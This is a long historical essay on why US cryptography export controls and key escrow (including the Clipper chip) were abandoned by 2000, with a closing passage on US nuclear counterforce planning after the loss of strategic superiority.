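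The State Department licensed exports of munitions. The Commerce Department licensed "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), part of a study that Congress had requested, compares the two systems:

| | State Department | Commerce Department |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Usually a separate licence for each export | Often a general licence, with no prior approval |
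| Time limit for a decision | None | 120 days |
| Grounds for refusal | Broad, such as the national interest | Narrow, such as likely diversion to a banned country |
| Foreign suppliers of the same thing | Officials may ignore them | Officials must consider them |
| Review by a judge | No | Yes |

The rule with the largest consequences let State Department officials refuse a licence without asking whether the customer could buy an equivalent product from a foreign supplier. The process therefore did not require anyone to check the premise that strong cryptography had few makers.

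The State Department acted on the advice of other agencies, chiefly the NSA in the case of cryptography. According to *It Came From Planet Clipper*, a legal study of the period, the NSA had the main responsibility for setting the policy. Companies that failed to get a licence often never learned why, because the reasons could be secret.

The licensing system suited cipher machines better than software. A licence had to name the final customer, but software companies usually sold through dealers who did not know who the buyers were or would not say. Officials told the National Research Council that they decided most applications within weeks. Companies answered that this did not count the months they spent beforehand negotiating what they would have to change. One firm had waited more than a year for permission to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices.

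The government loosened the rules in stages. Until 1983 every export of cryptography needed its own licence. In 1990 the State Department gave the Commerce Department control over exports of all products that checked a user's identity or detected tampering without hiding content. Banks could have strong encryption for financial transactions because officials wanted to protect the world's financial system.

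A larger concession came in 1992, when the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of cryptographic software, on quick approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. Software qualified if it used either of two RSA algorithms and prevented users from altering the encryption. Its maker also had to encrypt a test message with a key from the State Department and return the right answer. The National Research Council found no analysis behind the 40-bit limit and thought it was most likely a political compromise.

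### One version for everybody

No law restricted the encryption that Americans could buy or use at home, but the export rules weakened it anyway. American software firms made about half of their sales abroad. Writing a second version with a longer key would have cost a firm less than marketing, supporting and maintaining two products and making them work with each other. Diffie and Landau add that a stronger American version would have shown foreign customers that theirs was inferior. Few buyers cared enough about security to pay the extra cost, so companies tended to make one product weak enough to export.

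Even when a company made two versions, Americans could still end up with the weaker one. Netscape's boxed web browser, sold in the United States and Canada, normally used 128-bit keys. The company limited the downloadable version to 40 bits because people abroad could get it. Downloading was much more convenient, so the weaker version became far more common even among Americans. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module. American users could replace it, but the National Research Council expected that many would not.

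The rules also damaged software that was not meant to keep anything secret. Kerberos, a program that checks the identity of users on a network, could also encrypt their connections. To stay within the law, most sites that distributed it removed all the cryptographic code, including the part that checked identities.

Diffie and Landau think the government came to use export controls at least as much for their effect at home as abroad. Neither was neutral, since both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company, and Whitfield Diffie had helped to invent the cryptography that protects internet commerce. But the FBI, which wanted limits on encryption inside the United States, told the National Research Council that the controls "may well have slowed" domestic sales. The FBI's statement shows that the government knew about this effect, but not that anyone designed the controls to produce it.

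### Too many makers

The government helped to end the scarcity. In 1975 the National Bureau of Standards, part of the Commerce Department, proposed a public encryption algorithm for unclassified government data and recommended it to businesses. It adopted the algorithm as the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. IBM's original design had 128-bit keys, but the final version had 56-bit keys. Banisar (1999) writes in *Stopping Science* that IBM cut the key at the NSA's insistence, while a congressional review concluded that IBM had made its changes freely. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) notes that other changes the NSA suggested seem to have strengthened the algorithm against an attack that few outsiders then knew about. American companies could rarely get a licence to export DES products, but the standard was public, so any competent programmer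 abroad could implement it.

Until the 1970s, two people also had to agree on a secret key before they could communicate securely. Diffie, Martin Hellman of Stanford University and other academics removed that requirement with public-key cryptography. In its simplest form, each person publishes one key and keeps a related one private, and anyone can use the public key to scramble a message that only the private key can unscramble. Strangers can then communicate securely even over a tapped line.

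The NSA tried to slow this research:

- In 1977 it told the National Science Foundation, which funds academic research, that federal law gave the NSA control over cryptography. The foundation consulted its lawyers and disagreed.
- An NSA employee warned an engineers' society that a conference talk by Hellman's group might break export law. The speakers consulted Stanford's lawyers and went ahead.
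- In 1978 it obtained secrecy orders on the patent applications of two inventors with no government ties, George Davida and Carl Nicolai. When the orders became public, it withdrew them and called them mistakes.

In 1979 the NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, publicly warned that unrestrained discussion of cryptography would seriously damage signals intelligence. The agency hoped that a committee of the American Council on Education, a university association, would recommend legal restraints, but the committee proposed only that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. These reviews began in 1980 and led to few requests for changes. By the late 1990s, according to Banisar, almost nobody without ties to the agency took part.

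Diffie and Landau call the attempt to control research a dramatic failure. They argue that the government then concentrated on products, which it could still control because they had manufacturers who needed licences. Soon there was software that had no manufacturer in the usual sense. In the early 1990s Philip Zimmermann, a programmer new to cryptography, wrote Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, which encrypted e-mail with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. By 1993 people could get it free in much of the world. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year and then dropped the case without explanation. MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could easily read, and the government did not challenge it.

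Open-source software, whose code is published for anyone to use and change, made the problem widespread. Loose groups of volunteers in several countries wrote it, so the government had no single company to license. If an operating system left the United States without encryption, foreign programmers could add it themselves. The question of whether the government could restrict published code at all went to the courts.

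Ordinary foreign companies were making encryption products as well. In June 1993 the Software Publishers Association, an American trade body, announced that it had found 133 American encryption products and 143 foreign ones, 48 of which used DES (*SPA Press Release*, forwarded to a mailing list by Mulivor, 1993). That October Walker (1993), the president of a computer security firm, told a House committee that the controls penalised American business without stopping good cryptography from being available abroad.

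The association was lobbying for looser rules, and Walker was speaking partly on its behalf. The count was also preliminary, because the association had not yet examined 63 of the 143 foreign products, and it did not measure how good the products were or how many people used them. The National Research Council later looked through brochures and manuals for foreign products and found many bad designs. One British program accepted keys of a single character, and an Israeli one had a "super-password" that the seller supplied. But the council had no reason to think comparable American products were better on average.

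The best evidence for the government's side was a January 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA. It found no foreign general-purpose software, such as word processors, with encryption built in. Most people would use encryption only if it came inside a product they wanted for something else, and American companies dominated that market. The National Research Council therefore concluded that the controls had slowed the use of cryptography around the world. It also noted that major powers made their own codes, which American export rules could not restrict.

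By 1993 the premise had failed for any foreign government or company determined to get strong encryption, though it still more or less held for people who used whatever came with their computers. The 1993 count is a reasonable date from which to say the government had notice, because it could have bought and tested the foreign products. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, found that foreign development was spreading to more countries and that products for e-mail and private networks were growing especially fast.

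### Counting keys

The 1992 agreement depended on a second assumption, that one could choose a key length short enough for governments to break and long enough to keep out everyone else. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, and if an algorithm has no flaw, an eavesdropper has to try them one by one. On average the right key turns up halfway through. The numbers are

2⁴⁰ = 1,099,511,627,776, or about 1.1 trillion keys,

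2⁵⁶ ÷ 2⁴⁰ = 2¹⁶ = 65,536.

Each bit added to a key doubles the eavesdropper's work and adds almost none for the user, so a 56-bit key is 65,536 times harder to find than a 40-bit one.

In July 1995 Hal Finney, a programmer, published a recording of a Netscape session with 40-bit encryption and challenged people to decrypt it. Damien Doligez, a researcher at the French computing institute INRIA, announced the solution in August in *SSL challenge -- broken*. He found the key in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers to try a little more than half of the possibilities. David Byers in Sweden and Eric Young in Britain found it independently, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *1995-97* (2005). Doligez concluded that the exportable system was too weak to resist amateurs.

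Someone on another mailing list disputed this in *Re: SSL challenge -- broken !* (1995), arguing that nobody would tie up 120 workstations to steal one credit card number when there were hundreds of cheaper ways. That was a fair point in 1995, but it depended on the price of computing, and the price was falling quickly. Clayton, in *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys*, and the National Research Council record what happened over the next three years:

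| Date | Key | Equipment | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1995 | 40 bits | About 120 workstations and a few parallel computers | 8 days |
| January 1996 | 40 bits | One $83,000 graphics computer | 8 days |
| January 1997 | 40 bits | Clusters of university computers | 3.5 hours |
| Mid-1997 | 56 bits (DES) | Up to 14,000 computers in a day, over the internet | About 90 days |
| Early 1998 | 56 bits (DES) | Tens of thousands of computers, over the internet | 39 days |
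| July 1998 | 56 bits (DES) | One purpose-built machine | 56 hours |

Doligez's computers would have needed more than 1,400 years to break a 56-bit key. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, broke one in July 1998 with a machine that cost less than $250,000. EFF had built it in under a year from an ordinary personal computer and a large array of custom chips. EFF said it wanted to answer officials who maintained that breaking one DES message would take months and networks worth millions of dollars. The machine tried about 88.8 billion keys a second. By luck, it found the key after searching only a quarter of the possible keys, but the average search would have taken nearly five days.

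Specialists had long expected something like this. In 1977, the year the government adopted DES, Diffie and Hellman published a design for a $20 million machine that would find one key a day. In 1993 another cryptographer, Michael Wiener, calculated that a $1 million machine could find a key every three and a half hours. None of them built such a machine, so officials could go on doubting that one would work until 1998, when a small charity had one running.

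### Why the NSA disliked even weak encryption

Diffie and Landau attribute the NSA's reluctance to allow even 40-bit keys, which its computers could presumably break easily, to the way interception works. Equipment monitoring a busy communications channel has a fraction of a second to select which messages to record, and it cannot select encrypted messages by content. Encryption itself marks a message as interesting when few people use it, but once many do, the equipment has to record everything or select messages without knowing what they contain.

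At the speed of the 1998 machine, finding a 40-bit key would take roughly six seconds on average, so one machine could read some 14,000 messages a day. That is enough to follow one suspect but far too few to search a country's traffic. Diffie and Landau estimate that encrypting even a few per cent of the world's communications with 40-bit keys would have been a formidable barrier to signals intelligence.

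The export rules could therefore keep helping the NSA well after they had stopped keeping strong codes from anyone determined to get them, because most people's software did not encrypt by default. Senior intelligence officials told the National Research Council that their ability to intercept would inevitably decline in the long run. The controls were meant to delay that decline, and by that standard they were of some use to the agency well into the 1990s.

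### The Clipper chip

By 1992 the FBI and the NSA also faced a problem inside the United States, where export rules did not apply. AT&T announced a device that would encrypt ordinary telephone calls with DES, and officials feared that criminals would buy it to defeat wiretaps. The NSA hurriedly drew up an alternative and persuaded AT&T to use it instead. In April 1993 the White House announced the result, the Clipper chip, which would give everyone strong encryption while the government held a spare key. Officials were trying to keep the same aim by other means, as American air commanders had done when they found escorts for their bombers.

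In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) explains how the Clipper chip worked. The chip encrypted calls with Skipjack, a secret NSA algorithm with an 80-bit key. Each call had its own session key, and each chip had a permanent key. When the government had the chips made, it split each permanent key into two parts and gave one to each of two agencies. Before a call could begin, the chip had to send a "law enforcement access field", which contained its serial number and a copy of the session key encrypted with the permanent key.

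Investigators with legal authority for a wiretap would record this field along with the call and read the serial number from it with a key common to all the chips. They would take the number to the two agencies, combine the two parts of the permanent key, and use it to recover the session key and decrypt the call. To stop people from leaving the field out, the designers made the chip at the other end decrypt nothing until it received a field that passed its validity check.

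The NSA had given Matt Blaze, of AT&T's research laboratory, a card with a related chip to experiment with. In 1994 he found that this check was weak. A user could pass it with a field that looked valid but was useless to investigators, and so use the strong encryption without giving the government access. The story made the front page of the *New York Times*.

Blaze does not think this was what killed the scheme. Nearly all the written comments the government received had opposed it. A store of everyone's spare keys would be a target for spies. Software was becoming able to encrypt at almost no cost, while Clipper required a special chip, in telephones that cost more than $1,000 each. AT&T was the only company that made a full product with it. The government adopted Clipper as a voluntary standard in February 1994, and by the middle of that year, according to MIT OpenCourseWare, it was dead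 as a serious proposal.

Clipper depended on the same premise as the export controls. Criminals and foreign governments would not use a system that Washington could read if they could get another one. In February 1993, two months before the Clipper announcement, the FBI, the NSA and the Justice Department advised the National Security Council that technical solutions would work only if every encryption product contained them, and that this would take a law. Late that year the council rejected a ban on other encryption as politically unfeasible, so Clipper had to compete with DES and PGP, neither of which gave the government a copy of the keys.

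## Why did the US government give up most of its cryptography controls by 2000?

By the end of 1997, the US government had largely lost hope of key escrow, in which a third party would keep spare keys for investigators. It kept most of its limits on encryption exports until January 2000. Companies' fear of losing foreign customers probably did the most to end key escrow. That fear also helped end the export limits, as did pressure from Congress and the Defense Department's own need for strong commercial encryption.

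### From Clipper to the rules of 2000

The National Research Council gave Congress its study of cryptography policy in May 1996. Its panel of 16 experts included many former officials, and 13 members had security clearances, so opponents of the controls expected it to side with the government. Instead, Diffie and Landau record, the panel concluded that the benefits of wider encryption outweighed the costs. It wanted the government to make DES products easy to export and to loosen the other controls gradually. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, the panel also called key escrow unproven and advised the government to experiment with it but not promote it aggressively.

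In two memos from that September, which the CIA later released, its director, John Deutch, explained the options to President Clinton and Vice President Gore. He admitted in both the longer first memo and *Modifications to Encryption Proposal* (Deutch, 1996) that the council's report supported the software industry. He advised against banning encryption that lacked spare keys, because he did not expect such a law to pass in the United States or in countries such as Germany and Japan. He also advised against leaving the rules unchanged, warning that Congress might then abolish the controls and that foreign companies would develop the products American companies could not sell.

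Deutch proposed a bargain, which Gore announced on 1 October 1996. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery". This was a new name for key escrow, and it usually meant that a private firm would hold the spare key. Companies had to show progress to renew their six-month licences. The Justice Department had objected that companies might not keep their promises, and the White House science office had correctly warned that the government would find the concession hard to take back.

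In November 1996, Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's list of munitions to the Commerce Department. Commerce officials normally had to consider whether foreigners could buy the same thing elsewhere, which the State Department had never had to do. Clinton (1996), in *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*, removed that requirement for encryption. He declared that exports could do harm "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad, and that the facts about foreign supply were too secret to publish or put before a judge. The controls could therefore remain even if strong cryptography was widely available abroad.

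Key recovery still needed companies willing to build it. Eleven of them, including Apple and IBM, formed an alliance to do so, and more than 50 eventually joined. But in September 1997 Jim Bidzos, the head of RSA Data Security, a member of the alliance, wrote in the *New York Times* that key recovery was like handing the government the keys to people's personal and professional lives. That month Louis Freeh, the director of the FBI, told senators he wanted a law requiring manufacturers to include key recovery. Gore said this was only the FBI's view. In the spring of 1998 the commerce secretary, William Daley, called the policy's implementation a failure.

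The export rules then changed three times in two years:

| Rules | What companies could export | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Before December 1996 | Keys of up to 40 bits, with exceptions such as banking | Quick review for approved algorithms |
| December 1996 | 56 bits; any length with key recovery | For 56 bits, a promise to develop key recovery |
| Announced September 1998 | 56 bits; any length to insurers, health companies, online merchants and American firms' subsidiaries | One review per product |
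| January 2000 | Any length to customers other than governments; "retail" products to governments too | One review per product, and reports on many sales |
| Announced July 2000 | Any length to any customer in the European Union and eight other countries | Notice to the Commerce Department, with no 30-day wait |

In 1998 the United States relaxed its export rules, except for seven countries that it listed as sponsors of terrorism. The change came two months after EFF's machine broke a 56-bit key. Diffie and Landau call it "too little, too late", because customers by then wanted 128 bits.

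American diplomats had one more success in December 1998. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinate their export controls, had allowed its members to export mass-market encryption software with keys of any length. The members now agreed to exempt such products from controls only if their keys were no longer than 64 bits. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) describes this as closing a loophole. But each country could apply the agreement as it liked, and within a year the United States had announced looser rules than it had persuaded the others to accept.

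If the government had notice in June 1993, when the software publishers counted 143 foreign encryption products, it took about six and a half years to revise its doctrine.

### Why key escrow failed

In *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin tried to find out what ended key escrow by interviewing people who had been involved. They approached 55 people between October 2020 and March 2021, of whom about 30 per cent replied and 11 agreed to an interview. Jarvis and Martin asked all 11 the same questions by video, usually in the same order, and compared the answers with documents from the period.

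The 11 included four former officials: Stewart Baker and Richard George of the NSA, William Reinsch of the Commerce Department, and Bruce McConnell, who had co-chaired the government's working group on encryption. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist, had advised the FBI and publicly defended Clipper. Bidzos and a lobbyist for the software publishers represented industry, and the other four came from groups that campaigned for privacy and civil liberties.

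Jarvis and Martin conclude that industry's objections were decisive. Companies argued that no foreign customer would buy a product the US government could read, and that foreign firms would take the business. McConnell said industry was "the strongest voice and the biggest factor", and that by late 1997 officials generally felt they were holding back American companies for nothing. Denning also thought industry had perhaps mattered most. Reinsch would not name a single cause, but said everybody understood the scheme could not work if companies did not want it to. He also gave a security argument for letting companies sell abroad. If foreigners were going to buy encryption anyway, he preferred them to buy American products, which the government could study, rather than Israeli or Russian ones it knew nothing about.

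Baker agreed that the argument about foreign sales had been powerful, but said nobody had tested it. He thought companies might have sold escrowed products in Turkey, for example, if Turkish authorities had held the keys. He said that nobody wanted to try this and that nobody relied on the NSA for market research.

Foreign governments made industry's argument more believable. France supported the American proposal, while Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland opposed it. In 1997 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published guidelines under which national policies "may allow" lawful access to keys. Marc Rotenberg, a privacy campaigner whom Jarvis and Martin interviewed, remembers this as an explicit rejection, but that is too strong, and the Congressional Research Service reads the guidelines as neither endorsing nor rejecting access. That October the European Commission was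 clearer, warning that such schemes might keep people from doing business online. Without other countries' agreement, American companies that put key recovery in their products would have had to compete with foreign companies that didn't.

Technical criticism seems to have mattered less. Blaze found the flaw in Clipper in 1994, three years before the government lost hope of escrow. In May 1997, leading cryptographers warned that key recovery would be costly and would create new ways to steal data. Jim Dempsey, a civil liberties lawyer, thought their report stopped officials from simply asking people to trust them. But McConnell called PGP "background noise", and other interviewees said it was too hard for ordinary people to use. Baker said the NSA worried about large companies, because it expected small ones to make mistakes it could exploit.

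The study has limitations because its interviewees were recalling events from more than 23 years earlier. Jarvis and Martin acknowledge that secrecy laws may have limited what some could say, and that others may have been protecting their reputations or former employers. Bidzos credited lobbying he had helped to organise. No FBI official took part, although the FBI wanted escrow more than any other agency. Deutch's memos are the strongest support for the conclusion because he was already worrying about market share and foreign competitors in 1996, so he was not explaining a defeat in hindsight. But he also worried about Congress, to which Jarvis and Martin's interviewees gave little weight.

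George, a former NSA technical director, was the only clear dissenter on industry's role. He "didn't see industry as being a big influencer" and thought court rulings and public anger about privacy had ended the policy. Jarvis and Martin question whether he was in a position to see the lobbying.

### The court cases

The mathematician Daniel Bernstein wrote Snuffle, a short program that encrypted messages using a hash function, a tool for checking whether data has changed. Although the hash function was legal to export, Bernstein spent years seeking permission to publish Snuffle, and in 1995 he sued with EFF's support. In 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel in California ruled that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech protected by the First Amendment. She then ruled that the State Department's licensing was an unlawful restraint on speech, and in August 1997 she reached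 the same conclusion about the Commerce Department's new rules.

Philip Karn, an engineer, had permission to export a book of encryption source code but not a disk containing the same code. A judge in Washington dismissed his case in March 1996, treating the matter as a foreign policy decision for the president. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to teach and publish encryption programs without a licence. Jarvis and Martin write that a judge gave him a preliminary injunction in late 1996, but the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes a ruling against him in 1998, which an appeals court reversed in April 2000. If the Research Service's account is complete, only one judge had ruled against the government by the end of 1997, and another had ruled for it.

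That makes George's explanation doubtful for key escrow. McConnell also said that the working group's briefings and its papers for the president never mentioned the cases as relevant. The Justice Department reviewed those papers and, as Jarvis and Martin point out, may have had its own reasons for leaving the cases out.

The courts had more influence on the export rules. In May 1999 a federal appeals court agreed with Patel by two votes to one, objecting that the rules set no firm deadlines and allowed no review by a judge. The government asked for a rehearing, and the court withdrew its opinion in September. In January 2000 the government published new rules that, unlike an earlier draft, let people publish source code freely if they charged no royalty. The appeals court then sent the case back to be reconsidered under the new rules, and Commerce told Bernstein that he could post his code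 online. Diffie and Landau say the government was delighted to avoid a Supreme Court ruling. The case probably explains why the source code provision was so generous, but not why the government also freed commercial products that no court had considered separately.

### Why the export limits went

Diffie and Landau begin their explanation for the end of the export limits with the internet. Online commerce needed encryption, and the internet made it almost impossible to keep software in one country. Open-source programmers made this even harder. In March 1998, the American company Network Associates, which had bought PGP, showed how little the rules could achieve. It could not export the software, but books were exempt, so a Swiss company wrote its own version from a book by Zimmermann, and a Dutch firm sold it under the PGP name.

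Congress added pressure through the Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) bill, which would have ended most of the controls by law. Eventually 258 of the 435 members of the House sponsored it, and five committees had approved versions of it by 23 July 1999. But the armed services and intelligence committees had rewritten it to strengthen the president's power over exports, and the House Rules Committee still had to choose among the five versions, which it never did. The bill was therefore further from passing than Diffie and Landau suggest in saying that it was on its way to the House floor when the White House gave in.

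The day after the announcement, McCullagh (1999) pointed out in *Decoding the Crypto Policy Change* that opponents in the Senate could have blocked the bill and that Clinton had threatened to veto it. He also doubted that Gore's need for Silicon Valley's support in the coming presidential election was enough to explain the change, because technology executives cared more about other issues.

Congress could still influence the terms, but by changing the rules itself, the administration kept the power to change them again. The new policy kept two requirements that the deputy defense secretary, John Hamre, considered essential: a technical review before a product left the country and reports on where it had gone. At the announcement on 16 September 1999, he said that the SAFE bill would have removed both.

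In the White House's *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg* (1999), Hamre also denied that the government had sacrificed national security to please industry. He said his department had written the first draft of the strategy and needed strong encryption because it was the largest single organisation operating online. Cohen, Reno and colleagues (1999) reported in *Preserving America's Privacy and Security in the Next Century* that 95 per cent of the department's communications went over public circuits or used commercial software and hardware. The department could not afford to have everything custom-made, and American companies would not build strong encryption into ordinary products until they could export them.

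Hamre had an obvious reason to present a retreat as his own idea, but the Defense Department's need was real, and it changed what government officials wanted. Attorney General Janet Reno was less consistent. Her prepared statement said the announcement "substantially relaxes export controls", but when a reporter later asked whether it relaxed restrictions, she answered "No".

The NSA was also less committed to the controls than it had been. Diffie and Landau argue that officials could not publicly defend spying on friendly countries, so they talked about terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles. The officials' proposals came to fit the needs of police, who want to read one suspect's messages with a court order. The NSA wanted to collect very large amounts of foreign traffic, and escrow did little to help with that. Diffie and Landau say in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*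 that the NSA approved both of the changes made in 2000, knowing that there would be more traffic it could not read.

The July 2000 change is the easiest to explain. European trust in American policy had fallen after a report to the European Parliament described Echelon, a network through which the United States and its closest allies intercepted commercial communications. In June 2000 the European Union ended its controls on encryption exports among its members and to close partners. The United States followed a month later, and the White House's *Administration Updates Encryption Export Policy* (2000) gave the competitiveness of American industry as the reason.

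### What outlasted the controls

The new rules were looser for products the government could no longer keep scarce. Anyone could buy a strong web browser, but foreign governments outside the favoured countries still needed a licence for many other products, and large network equipment did not count as "retail". Diffie and Landau note that national communications systems are the main target of American signals intelligence. Keeping tighter controls on network equipment was a sensible way to narrow the doctrine, because few companies made it and their customers were easy to identify.

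Export licensing had become mostly a formality. The Commerce Department refused nine of the 851 encryption export applications it decided in fiscal year 2000 and returned another 243 without a decision. Its report the next year still quoted Clinton's declaration that exports could do harm regardless of what foreign companies were selling.

After the attacks of September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption. The Bush administration did not support him, and he gave up within weeks. No later administration has restored a general ceiling on key length. In 2026 strong encryption is still on the Commerce Department's control list, but companies can export most products without a licence, often after classifying the product themselves and filing a yearly report. The government still reviews or licenses some sensitive items, such as advanced network equipment and code-breaking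 tools. Since 2021 people who publish source code that uses standard algorithms have not had to notify the government.

The NSA meanwhile looked for other ways to read encrypted messages. Hamre said in 1999 that his department would need new tools and that he could not discuss parts of the budget. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed in 2013 a programme called BULLRUN to influence encryption standards and insert weaknesses into commercial products. A 2010 British intelligence document described a decade of such efforts, so they would have begun at about the time the export limits ended. Jarvis and Martin suggest that the government may have turned to covert methods because it had lost the public argument. The timing fits, but they have no document confirming this.

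The best-known case concerned Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating the random numbers from which software makes keys. Anyone who can predict those numbers can work out the keys. Researchers found a weakness in the method in 2007, and the *New York Times* reported in 2013 that NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had put the weakness there. RSA, which under Bidzos had fought the export controls, used the method by default in one of its products.

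The export rules also left weak code behind. They had limited the public keys that protect web connections to 512 bits. Public keys need far more bits than the secret keys in DES for the same strength, and *The 1999 Crypto Year-in-Review* (Schneier, 1999) described a team breaking a 512-bit key with about 300 computers over seven months. Software makers no longer needed these keys after the rules ended in 2000, but many never removed the code for them. In 2015, when breaking such a key had become cheap, computer scientists announced two flaws, FREAK and Logjam, which let an attacker on the network trick a modern browser and website into using the old 512-bit keys. The flaws put people at risk even if they had never bought an export product.

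Baker thinks that events have proved the NSA right. He told Jarvis and Martin that "the criminal misuse, the terrorist misuse, of really strong encryption is here", and he expects worse as its effects become clearer. Rotenberg replied that much more now depends on secure communication than in the early 1990s, so weakening it would be more dangerous. Baker gave no figures for the harm. He may be right about it, but he does not show that the controls could have prevented it. Criminals could already get PGP in 1993, and the export rules never stopped an American from using it.

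## Why did the United States keep planning to destroy Soviet nuclear forces after it lost its superiority?

During the 1960s the Soviet Union built so many long-range missiles that the United States could no longer hope to destroy nearly all of them in a first strike. This removed the premise of counterforce, the strategy of aiming nuclear weapons at the enemy's forces. American planners still kept Soviet nuclear forces at the top of their target lists until the end of the Cold War, and presidents of both parties asked for better ways to strike them.

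### What superiority made possible

Counterforce promised damage limitation: reducing the harm an enemy could do in a nuclear war by destroying its weapons first or intercepting them. How well a first strike does this depends on how many weapons it has to destroy. If the enemy has N weapons and the strike destroys a fraction p of them, the number left for retaliation is

N × (1 − p).

In 1962 the Soviet Union had only a few dozen missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet territory. A strike that destroyed 90 per cent of 40 missiles would leave four. Destroying 90 per cent of the 1,440 missiles the Soviets had by 1970 would leave 144, and leaving only four would require destroying 99.7 per cent. Four missiles could still kill millions of people, but superiority made striking first look much better than waiting for a Soviet attack.

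The first Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), which combined the nuclear war plans of the Air Force and the Navy, called for one massive strike. The United States could launch it in retaliation, or pre-emptively if intelligence showed that a Soviet attack was imminent. Planners in 1960 estimated that a pre-emptive attack with all their forces would kill 285 million people in the Soviet Union and China. That figure appears in Burr (2005), *The Nixon Administration, the SIOP, and the Search for Limited Nuclear Options*, a collection of declassified papers from the National Security Archive, a private research group.

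### The "no cities" speech and the war plan

Robert McNamara, who became defence secretary in 1961, thought this plan amounted to "spasm war". In June 1962 he told an audience at the University of Michigan that in a nuclear war the United States should aim at the enemy's forces, not its civilians. If American missiles spared Soviet cities at first, the Soviet government would have a reason to spare American ones. The United States would hold weapons back so that it could still threaten the cities it had spared.

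The new war plan, SIOP-63, seemed to match the speech. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ups and Downs of Counterforce* (2005), it aimed most weapons at Soviet forces and only 18 per cent at cities and industry. An association that supports the Air Force publishes the magazine, which has long favoured counterforce, and Burr's documents do not contain this figure. They do make it plausible. SIOP-63 set the pattern for American war plans until the mid-1970s, and Burr gives the numbers for 1971. Planners had three tasks:

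- Alpha: destroy nuclear forces outside cities, along with the main military and political control centres.
- Bravo: destroy other military forces outside cities.
- Charlie: destroy nuclear forces inside cities, and 70 per cent of urban industry.

The president could choose among five combinations:

| Attack | Tasks | Weapons, 1971 | Sites, 1971 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-emptive | Alpha | 3,200 | 1,700 |
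| Pre-emptive | Alpha and Bravo | 3,500 | 2,200 |
| Pre-emptive | All three | 4,200 | 6,500 |
| Retaliatory | Alpha and Bravo | 3,200 | 2,100 |
| Retaliatory | All three | 4,000 | 6,400 |

The Charlie task accounted for about 17 per cent of the weapons in the pre-emptive attack, raising the total from about 3,500 to 4,200. But even the smallest attack, which officially avoided cities, would have used some 3,200 nuclear weapons. Russell Dougherty, a former head of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, acknowledged that strikes on military targets would have caused tens of millions of civilian casualties.

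Kennedy heard a briefing on the plan on 14 September 1962, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. A note on a transcript of Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964) gives August as the plan's effective date, so it may already have been in force.

### Assured destruction on paper

McNamara soon changed his mind. In December 1963 he adopted assured destruction, which meant deterring an attack by being certain to be able to destroy the attacker's society in retaliation, and he announced it in February 1965. He required American forces to be able, after absorbing a surprise attack, to kill 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. In 1967 he said that 400 weapons of about one megaton each would exceed this standard, and that the forces on alert alone carried more than 2,200.

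The United States still had nuclear superiority in 1963, so losing it did not cause McNamara's turn to assured destruction. William Kaufmann, one of his aides, explained the change in a 1996 interview quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* (2001). After the Michigan speech, SAC had asked for some 10,000 Minuteman missiles, and McNamara kept asking, "What's the ceiling on this thing?" Counterforce set no ceiling, because each new Soviet missile was another target. The number of large Soviet cities hardly changed, so a standard based on destroying them let McNamara say when the United States had enough weapons. Kaufmann called assured destruction a device "to fend off the Air Force" and a "white lie". McNamara capped the long-range missile force at 1,054.

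McNamara never rewrote the war plan to match assured destruction. The 2005 article concludes that assured destruction "never went into actual effect", and Dougherty said, "We never targeted cities." The declassified record contradicts both claims. The Charlie task covered most of urban industry, and History News Network's *U.S. Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction of China and Soviet Union* reports that the plan in Johnson's time included an option for destroying the Soviet Union as a "viable" society. In 1969 the National Security Council staff estimated that even after a Soviet first strike, American forces could kill 90 million people, or 40 per cent of the Soviet population, nearly twice McNamara's standard.

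McNamara used assured destruction mainly to decide how many weapons to buy. The SIOP, the war plan that assigned their targets, could carry out assured destruction, but its first task was still to destroy Soviet nuclear forces.

### The forecast that failed

McNamara said in 1965 that there was no sign the Soviet Union wanted a nuclear force as large as the American one. The Central Intelligence Agency agreed, reasoning that Soviet leaders knew the United States would detect and match a build-up, and that they could not easily afford one. It forecast 400 to 700 operational Soviet long-range missiles by 1970. According to the magazine, the actual number was 1,440, at least twice the forecast, and the Soviet Union had reached parity in strategic missiles in 1969.

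The magazine has a stake in this story because Air Force intelligence expected more Soviet missiles than the CIA did and turned out to be right. In 1964 the CIA's director sent McNamara a report on the Air Force's dissent and asked him to handle it personally. A high estimate could also have increased the Air Force's budget, so civilians may have discounted its views.

Parity did not by itself defeat counterforce, which depends on how many enemy weapons would survive an attack rather than on which side has more. The clearest evidence that the premise of counterforce had failed is a 1971 report for a committee chaired by Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser. Drawing on a study by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, the report found that American forces "cannot significantly limit damage to the United States and its allies". Officials could have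 reached that view earlier.

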